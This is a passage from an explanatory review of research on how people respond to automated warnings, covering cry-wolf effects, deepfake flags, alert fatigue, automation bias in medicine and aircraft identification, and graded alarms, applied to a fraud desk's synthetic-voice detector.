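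Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, every student whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time relied on them, whether 10% or 50% of red lights were correct. But they varied only the share of faulty containers, so the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights, which could have hidden any damage from the false alarms. The experiments that varied the two independently are better evidence, and they suggest that spillover does occur, at least when people experience the errors themselves.

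The chemical-plant experiments show that even a few more misses can make people rely less on the absence of a warning. When students could check and the accuracy of green lights fell from 98% to 93%, the share of green lights they checked rose from zero to about 40%. With the extra task, the same fall in accuracy raised the share to only about 9%.

### Flags on deepfakes

Early studies of deepfake detectors found that people made little use of them. According to Josephs and colleagues, participants in a 2022 study by Matthew Groh and colleagues adjusted their answers only 24% of the time after seeing the model's prediction, and changed their minds only 12% of the time. In another 2022 study, by Boyd and colleagues, people working with a model that was 90% accurate were right only 63% of the time. These figures are historical, since both detectors and fakes have changed, but they show that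 people can make little use of an accurate flag.

People may resist a deepfake flag because they can't see for themselves that the video is fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed British adults five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9% of participants whose clips included a deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, about the same as the 34.1% among participants who saw only genuine clips. The researchers told a third group in advance that at least one clip was fake, and 21.6% of them selected only the deepfake.

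*Do content warnings help people spot a deepfake*, a working paper on the experiment, reports a rate of 10.7% without the warning, so the warning doubled the rate. The improvement may be partly due to the questions, since the unwarned group had to say whether anything seemed odd, while the warned group had to say which clips were fake. The warning made people look harder, but it also made them suspect genuine videos, and nearly half of the warned participants selected more than one clip. Of those who chose only one, about 40% were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

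A flag identifies a suspect video, but the viewer still has to trust the detector. Josephs and colleagues tried to make the evidence visible. They had 298 people rate videos and then reconsider after seeing a prediction that was always correct. Half read a sentence giving the model's estimate of whether the video was real or fake. The others saw the video again, with the face rippling and warping if it was fake. Participants revised their answers more often after the distortion than after the sentence, and their final accuracy was higher on fakes of medium and high difficulty. Because the predictions were never wrong, the experiment can't show whether a distorted version of a genuine video would persuade people just as easily.

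*Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined how a stated error rate affects people's use of flags. The 390 participants judged two sets of 32 face images, each labelled "real" or "synthetic" by what they believed was an AI detector. They read that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%. Neither detector existed, and in both sets half the images were fake and half the labels were wrong.

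Participants agreed with "synthetic" labels 53% to 63% of the time, depending on the group and the stated error rate, and with "real" labels 67% to 74% of the time. The labels were in fact no more accurate than chance, and participants who disagreed with a flag because the face looked real may have noticed that something was wrong. Still, they agreed with flags less often than the stated error rates would have justified. If the first detector had wrongly flagged only 3% of real images and caught 80% of fakes, 96% of its flags would have been correct. At a 30% error rate, 73% would have been correct.

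The stated false-alarm rate had inconsistent effects. Among participants who read nothing about the dangers of deepfakes, the higher rate reduced agreement with flags from 59% to 53% and raised agreement with "real" labels from 67% to 74%. They may have reasoned that a detector that flags images so readily would rarely miss a fake. Among those who first read about crimes involving deepfakes, the higher rate increased agreement with flags from 57% to 63%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these participants preferred a cautious detector, but they rated the risk no higher than the others did, so this explanation is doubtful. The results do suggest that people draw their own conclusions about misses when they learn only the false-alarm rate.

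### Believing the flag and still believing the video

People can also accept a warning without changing their judgement to match. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 participants in total. In the first two, participants watched what looked like a secretly filmed video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. They rated his guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with the midpoint labelled "impossible to say".

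In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those who first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" gave 0.62. A control group that couldn't hear the confession over background noise gave −0.29. The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. The video still influenced participants who said they believed the warning.

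A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating almost as much, to 0.73, although it barely changed whether people thought this particular video was fake. When the researchers falsely labelled a genuine version of the video a deepfake, the average rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. These figures are approximate because each group had only 34 to 48 people. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge a problem with the task. The official was invented and the participants knew nothing else about him, so some may have treated the fake confession as a clue within the story.

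Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a larger sample in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In their first experiment, 1,250 participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a local politician. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false" made viewers see the politician as less guilty, but they still saw the politician as more guilty than people who never watched the video did.

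The scoring may exaggerate how much of the video's effect remained after a warning. Half of the guilt score came from written answers. Someone who wrote that claims about a politician couldn't be confirmed received the middle mark, while someone who didn't mention him received the lowest. The control group had never heard the accusation and had little reason to mention it, so a warned participant could raise the score by accurately reporting an unproven claim. Even so, the two papers together give good reason to doubt that labeling a video cancels its effect. An employee who has heard a convincing voice may likewise still be influenced by it after reading that it is synthetic.

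### Alert fatigue, and the false alarms that people forgive

Clinicians call the cry-wolf problem alert fatigue. Software that checks prescriptions warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since the doctor may already know about the interaction and consider it acceptable.

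A 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues looked for the causes in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and their response to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. This suggests that clinicians were reacting to too many uninformative messages more than to tiredness or habituation. However, the data are observational, and visits with many reminders probably involve sicker patients and more urgent problems. A fraud desk could still apply the finding by suppressing repeated flags on a customer whom an employee has already verified.

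False alarms don't always make people less likely to follow later warnings. In a driving-simulator study published in 2016, Frederik Naujoks and colleagues gave 80 drivers warnings of hazards in city traffic. For some drivers, the system was only 60% reliable. Its false alarms reduced compliance with later warnings only if they had no apparent cause. A driver warned about a pedestrian who then stops at the kerb, for example, would see why the warning sounded. Compliance also fell only when the warnings combined sound with a visual display. Even with the unreliable systems, drivers had fewer critical situations than without any help.

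Air traffic controllers were similarly tolerant of false alerts. In a 2009 paper, Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 real conflict alerts and classed 45% of them as false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but there was no sign that their controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Controllers can see the traffic on their own screens, much as the students could check the containers. Someone who receives a "synthetic voice" flag with no explanation has far less information for judging whether it is correct.

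### When ignoring a warning is rational

Ignoring a warning is reasonable if acting on it would cost more, on average, than the harm it might prevent. With the earlier costs of 100 for a missed fraud and 10 for a false alarm, ignoring a flag with a PPV of 4.5% costs about 4.5 on average, while hanging up costs about 9.5. An employee who can only hang up or carry on should therefore ignore every flag, even though all 95 flagged frauds would get through. If a reliable check is available at a cost of 2, the employee should make the check instead, but if it costs more than about 4.5, ignoring the flag is again the best choice.

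An employee and their employer may have different incentives to act on the same flag. If a manager counts calls per hour, each check takes time the employee could spend on other calls, while the bank or its customer pays for the fraud. It can then be rational for the employee to ignore flags even though this is expensive for the bank, and better training wouldn't change that incentive.

A slow response is not always a bad one either. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots complied less with a collision alarm when its threshold was low and it gave more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task they were doing at the same time. The researchers had predicted that delay might help, because the paths of two aircraft become easier to judge as the aircraft get closer. They compared the two thresholds across separate experiments, the first with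 only 12 pilots, so the finding needs support from larger studies. Waiting would be much riskier where the evidence doesn't improve with time, or where a caller is about to transfer money.

People should also disregard a warning when they have better information than the detector, but they aren't good at knowing when they do. In the experiment with distorted faces, Josephs and colleagues found that participants who were more confident in their first answers were less likely to revise them, regardless of how accurate they were. Among equally confident participants, those who were better at spotting fakes were no less likely to revise their answers. The detector's predictions were always correct in this experiment, so following them would have corrected every wrong answer.

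## Why do people follow wrong warnings?

Following every warning lets a person correct their own mistakes when the detector is right, but it also makes them repeat the detector's mistakes. Researchers divide the errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on a false warning, as when a fraud-desk employee hangs up on an honest customer because the screen shows "synthetic voice". An error of omission is overlooking a problem because no warning appeared. For example, the employee may carry on with an unflagged call even though the caller got their own date of birth wrong.

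An employee shows bias when they give less weight to evidence already at hand, such as the wrong date of birth, than they would have given it without the detector. A bad outcome alone doesn't show this. Unflagged calls on the fraud desk are almost never fraudulent, so an employee who runs no extra checks on them is behaving sensibly, even if one turns out to be fraudulent.

Errors of commission are easier to study than errors of omission, because researchers can plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it. They can also be deadly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system failed to tell friend from foe, contributing to three deaths. Its operators' established practice was to favour the automated settings. To measure errors of omission, researchers need cases in which the system stays silent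 and people still have a chance to act. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, acknowledge that their experiment on aircraft identification lacked such cases.

### False findings in medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

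Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. These gaps probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they use right suggestions, which may have helped readers, as the baseline rather than no suggestion.

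*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides that missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries twice, once with marks from an AI system and once without. Some of the marks were false and pointed to harmless features, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without these false marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. The study had too few readers to show that long experience makes anyone immune to false marks, and the mammogram results suggest that it doesn't.

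Radiologists can also be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI system or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

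### Effort, track record, anchoring and responsibility

One explanation is that accepting a warning takes less work than checking it. The chemical-plant experiments support this, since students with an extra task mostly stopped checking an alarm that was right 70% of the time and followed it. Horowitz and Kahn's results are less clear. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

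In the harder rounds, participants who saw AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often. But some images in those rounds completely hid an identifying feature, so participants may have accepted the advice because they couldn't check it rather than to save effort.

A good track record also makes people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The description of an aid can also have a small effect. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers 1.7 percentage points more often when they read that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" than when they read that testing was still under way.

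Such trust is often reasonable. If a detector's flags are right 19 times in 20, an employee who always follows them will be right just as often, but will never catch a false alarm. A better detector gives fewer false alarms, but people may trust it more and so catch a smaller share of them.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first opinion one sees and adjust too little. It is best tested by giving some people the advice before they judge a case and others the same advice afterwards. In the aircraft experiment, everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the results can't separate anchoring from other causes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their ratings of mammograms after seeing AI output. Their answers were divided fairly evenly between having overlooked something the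 AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When residents changed only their stated confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. These answers suggest that some residents looked at the image again while others deferred to the AI, although people can't always say why they changed their minds.

People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. This explanation has the least evidence, since a proper test would have to vary who is accountable while keeping the advice the same, and the aircraft experiments didn't do that. It could apply especially to errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so an employee might expect little blame for letting an unflagged call through. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation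 of Cognitive Bias*, an article on AI in breast imaging, marks several of the biases it lists as theoretical because the evidence for them comes from other fields.

### Who is most likely to follow a wrong warning?

People who doubt their own answer are more likely to accept the machine's. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 master's students to find the missing panels in visual patterns. Students answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. When it differed from their own, they adopted it 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 35.9% at the highest. The researchers decided on this analysis after the experiment, and it covers only 206 answers.

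Confident people also revised their answers less often in the experiment with distorted faces, regardless of how accurate they were. Cohen's students solved only 37% of the puzzles unaided, but rated their confidence 3.66 out of 5 on average.

People who know a little about AI may be more willing to follow it than people who know nothing. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest score. The researchers see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. However, these estimates include changes to both right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether any group was better at telling good advice from bad. Three-quarters of participants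 also scored below about a third of the maximum, so the estimate for the highest scores is based on few people.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These rates include rounds with correct advice. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

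The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. This is possible, but the cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the other group, and they took part three years later. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is doubtful because, judging by the number of rounds analysed, it seems to include rounds in which people had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to change.

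Skilled people rarely abandon a right answer because of wrong advice, but they can still be harmed when that advice confirms a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On questions where the team conferred, the players agreed on an answer before seeing the AI suggestions. They rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7%) and somewhat more often failed to adopt a right suggestion after a wrong first answer (3.9%). But when one AI teammate repeated the team's mistake, the rate of failing to adopt a right answer rose to 64.5%, and the strongest teams were especially susceptible. Counting only changed answers would miss this harm, because the wrong suggestion led teams to keep their wrong answer.

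### When people and software both overestimate a rare danger

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with breast screening. In its example, mammography detects 80% of cancers, but because cancer is rare, only about 7% of women with a positive result have it. Many people, including doctors, put that chance at 80%, which is the detection rate. An employee on the fraud desk who made the same mistake would believe a flagged case had a 95% chance of being fraud, when the real chance is 4.5%, and would see little reason to check it.

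Software can also overestimate a rare danger. When some categories are much more common than others in the training data, a problem called class imbalance, a classifier can choose the common ones too often. Von Felten's team tested how the two problems interact by asking 46 British adults to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read that the cold was the most common human disease and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases of dengue. They used two AI tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and one trained on about 90% dengue cases. Each tool gave 30 right and 30 wrong suggestions.

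Compared with the balanced tool, the unbalanced tool doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold after seeing its advice. Over the 60 cases, participants using the unbalanced tool also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing any advice on the case. With the balanced tool, participants chose dengue less often over time.

Participants appear to have rejected many of the unbalanced tool's individual suggestions while still absorbing the impression that dengue was common. When their first answer was wrong and the tool's suggestion was right, they accepted the correction 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. When their first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced tool.

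The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so that result needs confirmation. They also conclude that participants mostly took dengue's rarity into account before receiving any advice. That seems generous, since participants chose dengue about 63% as often as a cold. If the same thing happened on a fraud desk, a detector designed as if half of all voices were synthetic could make employees more suspicious of unflagged callers too.

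### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Explanations are meant to help people judge whether advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment (they published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance). They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. An AI system that was right 75% of the time gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical details. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the details, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

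| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Final accuracy rose with the richest display because participants agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They didn't get much better at spotting its mistakes. In a signal detection analysis that counts following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, d′ rose only from about 0.31 to 0.38, while the criterion fell from about −0.31 to −0.56. Every group would have done better by accepting all of the advice, which was right 75% of the time.

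The same display could do harm where most warnings are false. Suppose it changed behaviour on the fraud desk by the same amounts, so that employees acted on 9.6% more of the correct flags and 8.4% more of the false ones. With 2,093 flags per 100,000 calls, they would stop about 9 more frauds and cut off about 168 more honest callers. At the earlier costs of 100 for a missed fraud and 10 for a false alarm, the desk would save about 900 from the extra frauds stopped but lose about 1,700 from the extra false alarms.

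The separate verdicts influenced participants only when the verdicts agreed. In those cases, showing them made participants follow correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Both verdicts came from the same underlying model, so they could share errors. A fraud desk that displayed two scores from one voice model might create the same false impression of independent confirmation.

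Explanations had no such drawback in one of Cohen's experiments. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Those who saw only its answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. Among those who also saw explanations written by the AI, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone. The students who saw explanations were better at telling right advice from wrong, but each group had only 20 people, and they still answered incorrectly more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

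On the visual puzzles, by contrast, explanations made the students more confident but not more accurate. A written argument about a written question is easier to check step by step than a verbal account of a visual pattern. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this match between explanation and task may matter, but the experiments also used different AI models, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. An employee who receives a fraud flag could check "number not on file for this customer" in a few seconds, but would find "unnatural pauses in the voice" hard to verify.

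### Disclaimers, training and deciding first

A disclaimer that AI can make mistakes is easy to add, but it doesn't show people which answers to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research, mostly on chatbots, in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings work. In one experiment they describe, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, interventions that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

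More specific information looks more promising. The review reports that cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In tests across three domains, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors. If a fraud detector's records show that it often flags callers on poor connections, a fraud desk could tell its staff, who could then doubt those flags in particular instead of all of them. Blanchard and colleagues caution that most of the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, not whether they became sceptical or tried to check it, so it is often unclear why a remedy worked.

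Training could provide the same kind of knowledge, but the West Point results can't show that it does, because cadets weren't randomly assigned to receive it. Practice with feedback may also help. Gor and colleagues found that the trivia teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament's collaborative rounds. Such feedback would be harder to provide at a fraud desk, because an employee who hangs up on an honest caller may never learn of the mistake.

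Cognitive forcing changes the procedure rather than the information by making people commit to an answer, or wait, before they see the advice. Mishra's team cites a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. The trivia teams always answered first, and their low rate of giving up right answers is consistent with that finding. But committing to an answer may also make people defend it. Von Felten's participants answered first too, and they rejected most of the unbalanced tool's valid corrections. A test of cognitive forcing therefore has to count rejected correct advice as well as accepted wrong advice.

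Forcing is also difficult to use when warnings appear on only a few cases. If the software asked employees for their own judgement only on flagged calls, the question would itself act as a flag. Asking on every call would avoid this but, at five seconds each, would take about 139 hours per 100,000 calls. Asking on flagged calls and a larger random sample of unflagged ones would take less time, and would still make employees pause over some calls that the detector had not flagged.

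## Do graded warnings and stated confidence work better than a plain alarm?

A binary alarm gives the same warning for a near-certain danger and a faint suspicion. People who can't check the alarms can't tell the two apart, so the cry-wolf effect can weaken their response to both. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a "likelihood alarm display" as a remedy. Participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitoring system showed them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. But the experiment had only four participants, and graded alarms did better than binary ones only when the workload was high.

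### What grading can gain

Later experiments at the Technical University of Berlin compared binary and graded alarms in a version of the simulated chemical plant from the cry-wolf experiments, with 30 faulty containers in every 100. A binary alarm with a low threshold gave 68 red lights per 100 containers, and 43% of them were correct. The graded alarms had the same sensitivity and lowest threshold, so they also gave 68 alerts, but they divided them by colour.

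| Alarm | Light | Alerts | Faulty containers | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 29 | 43% |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 29% |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 18% |

The remaining 32 containers got a green light, and one of them was faulty.

Suppose that nobody can check an alert and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. With the binary alarm, the best policy is to ignore every red light, which leads to 29 wrong decisions about the alerts. With three stages, people can answer the red lights and ignore the yellow ones, which leads to only 17. A fourth stage can't reduce this number because amber lights are right half the time, so answering them all produces as many mistakes as ignoring them all. Any benefit from the fourth stage must therefore come from its effect on people's behaviour.

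### Three stages or four?

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested these three alarms on 44 students, each of whom used only one, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). As in the first cry-wolf experiment, the students did arithmetic at the same time, could not check the containers, and learned beforehand how often each colour was correct.

Students with the binary alarm answered 38 of the 68 red lights. Those with three stages answered all 16 red lights but only 12 of the 52 yellow ones. With four stages, they answered all 16 red lights, 12 of the 18 amber ones and one of the 34 yellow ones. If they had chosen at random among lights of the same colour, they would have made about 35 wrong decisions with the binary alarm, 22 with three stages and 18 with four. Measured errors were also highest with the binary alarm and lowest with four stages, and the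 differences between all three alarms were statistically significant.

The four-stage group came close to the best possible result. The three-stage group did worse mainly because it responded to nearly a quarter of the yellow lights, an example of probability matching. Grading reduced unnecessary repairs but did not significantly reduce misses. It also made no difference to the students' arithmetic.

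The cry-wolf effect persisted with graded alarms, but it shifted to the weaker warnings, where ignoring an alert is more often right. Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier Berlin experiment with the same pattern. Participants answered about 70% of the binary alarms, but on a three-stage alarm they answered 99% of the red lights and 31% of the yellow ones. Bustamante and Bliss also concluded in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (2005) that likelihood information may make people respond less often overall while directing more of their responses to true alarms, especially when they are busy. A manager who judged a graded system by the share of alerts that staff answered could therefore mistake better responses for negligence.

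### More stages or a higher threshold?

The students given the four-stage alarm responded to most amber lights, as they did to red ones, and ignored nearly all yellow lights, as they would green ones. They may have mentally reduced the four stages to two. If so, a binary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding such an alarm to the comparison. It turned red only for containers that the four-stage alarm would have marked red or amber, and 69% of its alarms were correct. By itself, it missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers, while the low-threshold alarm missed one. Sixty students took part, and the analysis included 59.

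People missed the fewest faulty containers with the high-threshold alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more of them. They followed it so consistently that they all made the same number of mistakes. Their overall sensitivity (d′) was also highest with this alarm. The four-stage alarm improved d′ compared with the low-threshold binary alarm, but the three-stage alarm did not improve it significantly, unlike in the 2014 experiment.

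Many participants simplified the four-stage alarm, but in different ways. Ten of the 14 people who used it ignored at least 90% of yellow lights. Half answered at least 90% of amber lights, while others answered only some of them. This helps explain why the high-threshold alarm led to fewer misses. Its users couldn't tell the amber cases from the stronger ones, so they answered them all. Users of the four-stage alarm could see the amber light and had a reason to hesitate, and half of the amber lights they ignored would have been misses.

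The case for a high threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary repair. In the Berlin experiments, both lost the same number of points. If a miss lost 10 points and an unnecessary repair lost 1, people who answered every alert from the low-threshold alarm would lose 49 points per 100 containers, while people who followed the high-threshold alarm would lose about 81. But if they ignored low-threshold alarms as often as the 2014 students, who ignored 30 of 68, they would lose about 160. People would probably answer more often if they knew that a miss lost so many points, though these experiments didn't test that.

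Zirk's team recognises that designers will hesitate to raise a threshold because others may blame them for events the alarm misses, so the researchers see four stages as a compromise. They consider a high threshold more suitable in medicine, where a patient's condition often develops over time and a stricter alarm may sound later rather than never. A phone call in which the customer is about to send money leaves no time for a later alarm.

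Little evidence supports using more than four stages. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) compared alarms with three, four and five stages. Participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five stages than with three. Four and five stages did not differ significantly, but the experiment had only 48 participants, too few to rule out a small difference. Shurtleff (1991) had participants identify shapes as friend or foe, using either a binary alarm or one with four, six or eight stages. The four-stage and eight-stage versions did better than the binary alarm, but no graded version did significantly better than another.

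### Grading when people can check

Other participants in the earlier Berlin experiment could open a picture that showed a container's true condition. Those with a binary alarm checked 92% of the red lights. Those with a three-stage alarm checked 92% of the yellow lights but only 37% of the red ones, and mostly repaired the other red-light containers without looking. Both groups made similarly few wrong decisions, but the three-stage group did better at the arithmetic because they spent less time checking.

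The graded warnings mainly saved time. People had a good check available, and as in the cry-wolf experiments, it always gave the right answer. If the check had been slow or unreliable, the colours would probably have mattered more for accuracy too.

Grading brought no clear benefit in Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments. One possible reason is that the student pilots could also look at the traffic display. Another is that the amber border showed that two aircraft would pass close to the limit, not that the alarm was less likely to be correct. A pilot could be almost certain, for example, that an aircraft would pass just outside the limit. Grades of distance or urgency may be useful, but people can't use them to judge how far to trust the warning.

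### Which figure should people see?

Designers can tell people how often a warning is right instead of adding colours. Even for the same detector, they can choose from several figures, and Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three of them in an experiment with 60 university students. In a simulated drone flight, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair. They also reported whether a person appeared in any of four photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second.

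An automatic detector announced "Danger" when it found a threat, and threats appeared in 30% of trials. Each student used a weaker detector for 50 trials and a stronger one for another 50. Groups saw different measures of the detector's accuracy, given here in parentheses for the weaker detector. One group saw its overall reliability, which is the share of all its outputs that were correct (74%). Another saw its predictive values, which are the share of alarms that were correct, or PPV (54%), and the share of silences that were correct (92%). The last group saw its hit rate, which is the share of threats it announced (87%), and its correct-rejection rate, which is the share of harmless cases in which it stayed silent (69%).

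| Figures shown | Silences left unchecked, weaker detector | Silences left unchecked, stronger detector | Total score, weaker detector | Total score, stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

The detector's performance figures made no significant difference to how accurately students found threats. Students who saw hit and correct-rejection rates scored lower overall because they kept leaving the tracking task to check photographs that the detector had already cleared. Those who saw predictive values did this least, but their total scores weren't significantly better than those of students who saw only the overall reliability.

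The three kinds of figure had no detectable effect on how often students followed an alert without checking it. Most students checked most alerts from the weaker detector, and some said they found the tracking boring and preferred to look at the photographs. People with more absorbing work might respond differently.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance. By that standard, people should leave 92% of silences unchecked if 92% are correct. This is probability matching again, since nobody knows in advance which 8% are wrong. Checking after a silence from the weaker detector could gain less than 0.4 points on average, because it had about an 8% chance of finding a threat worth at most 5 points. Each check also interrupted the tracking task, so the students might have done best by never checking silences. The finding that predictive values led to better use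 of silence still holds.

Hit and correct-rejection rates are hard to use because people must combine them with the base rate, which the students didn't know. They might have done better if the researchers had given it to them. Du's team also cites earlier research showing that people reason more accurately with counts than with percentages. A fraud desk could apply both lessons by telling employees that "about 5 of every 100 flagged calls are fraudulent" on their phone line. If it told them instead that "the detector catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest calls," they would have to do the difficult calculation of how likely a flagged call is to be fraudulent.

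The design of the display can also matter. Du's review describes a 2011 experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson in which participants used an automatic aid to tell friendly soldiers from others. They relied on it more appropriately when the display combined the aid's verdict with its reliability than when the two appeared separately. But in a 2017 sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, rings that showed how likely each echo was to be a target didn't improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

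### Confidence shown by AI systems

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer, which works like a graded warning with up to a hundred stages. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), this was because people also struggled with the low-confidence cases.

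A low confidence score in effect leaves people to use their own judgement, which helps only if they judge those cases better than the AI does. For example, a noisy phone line might lower a fraud detector's confidence, but the same noise would make it hard for an employee to judge the voice.

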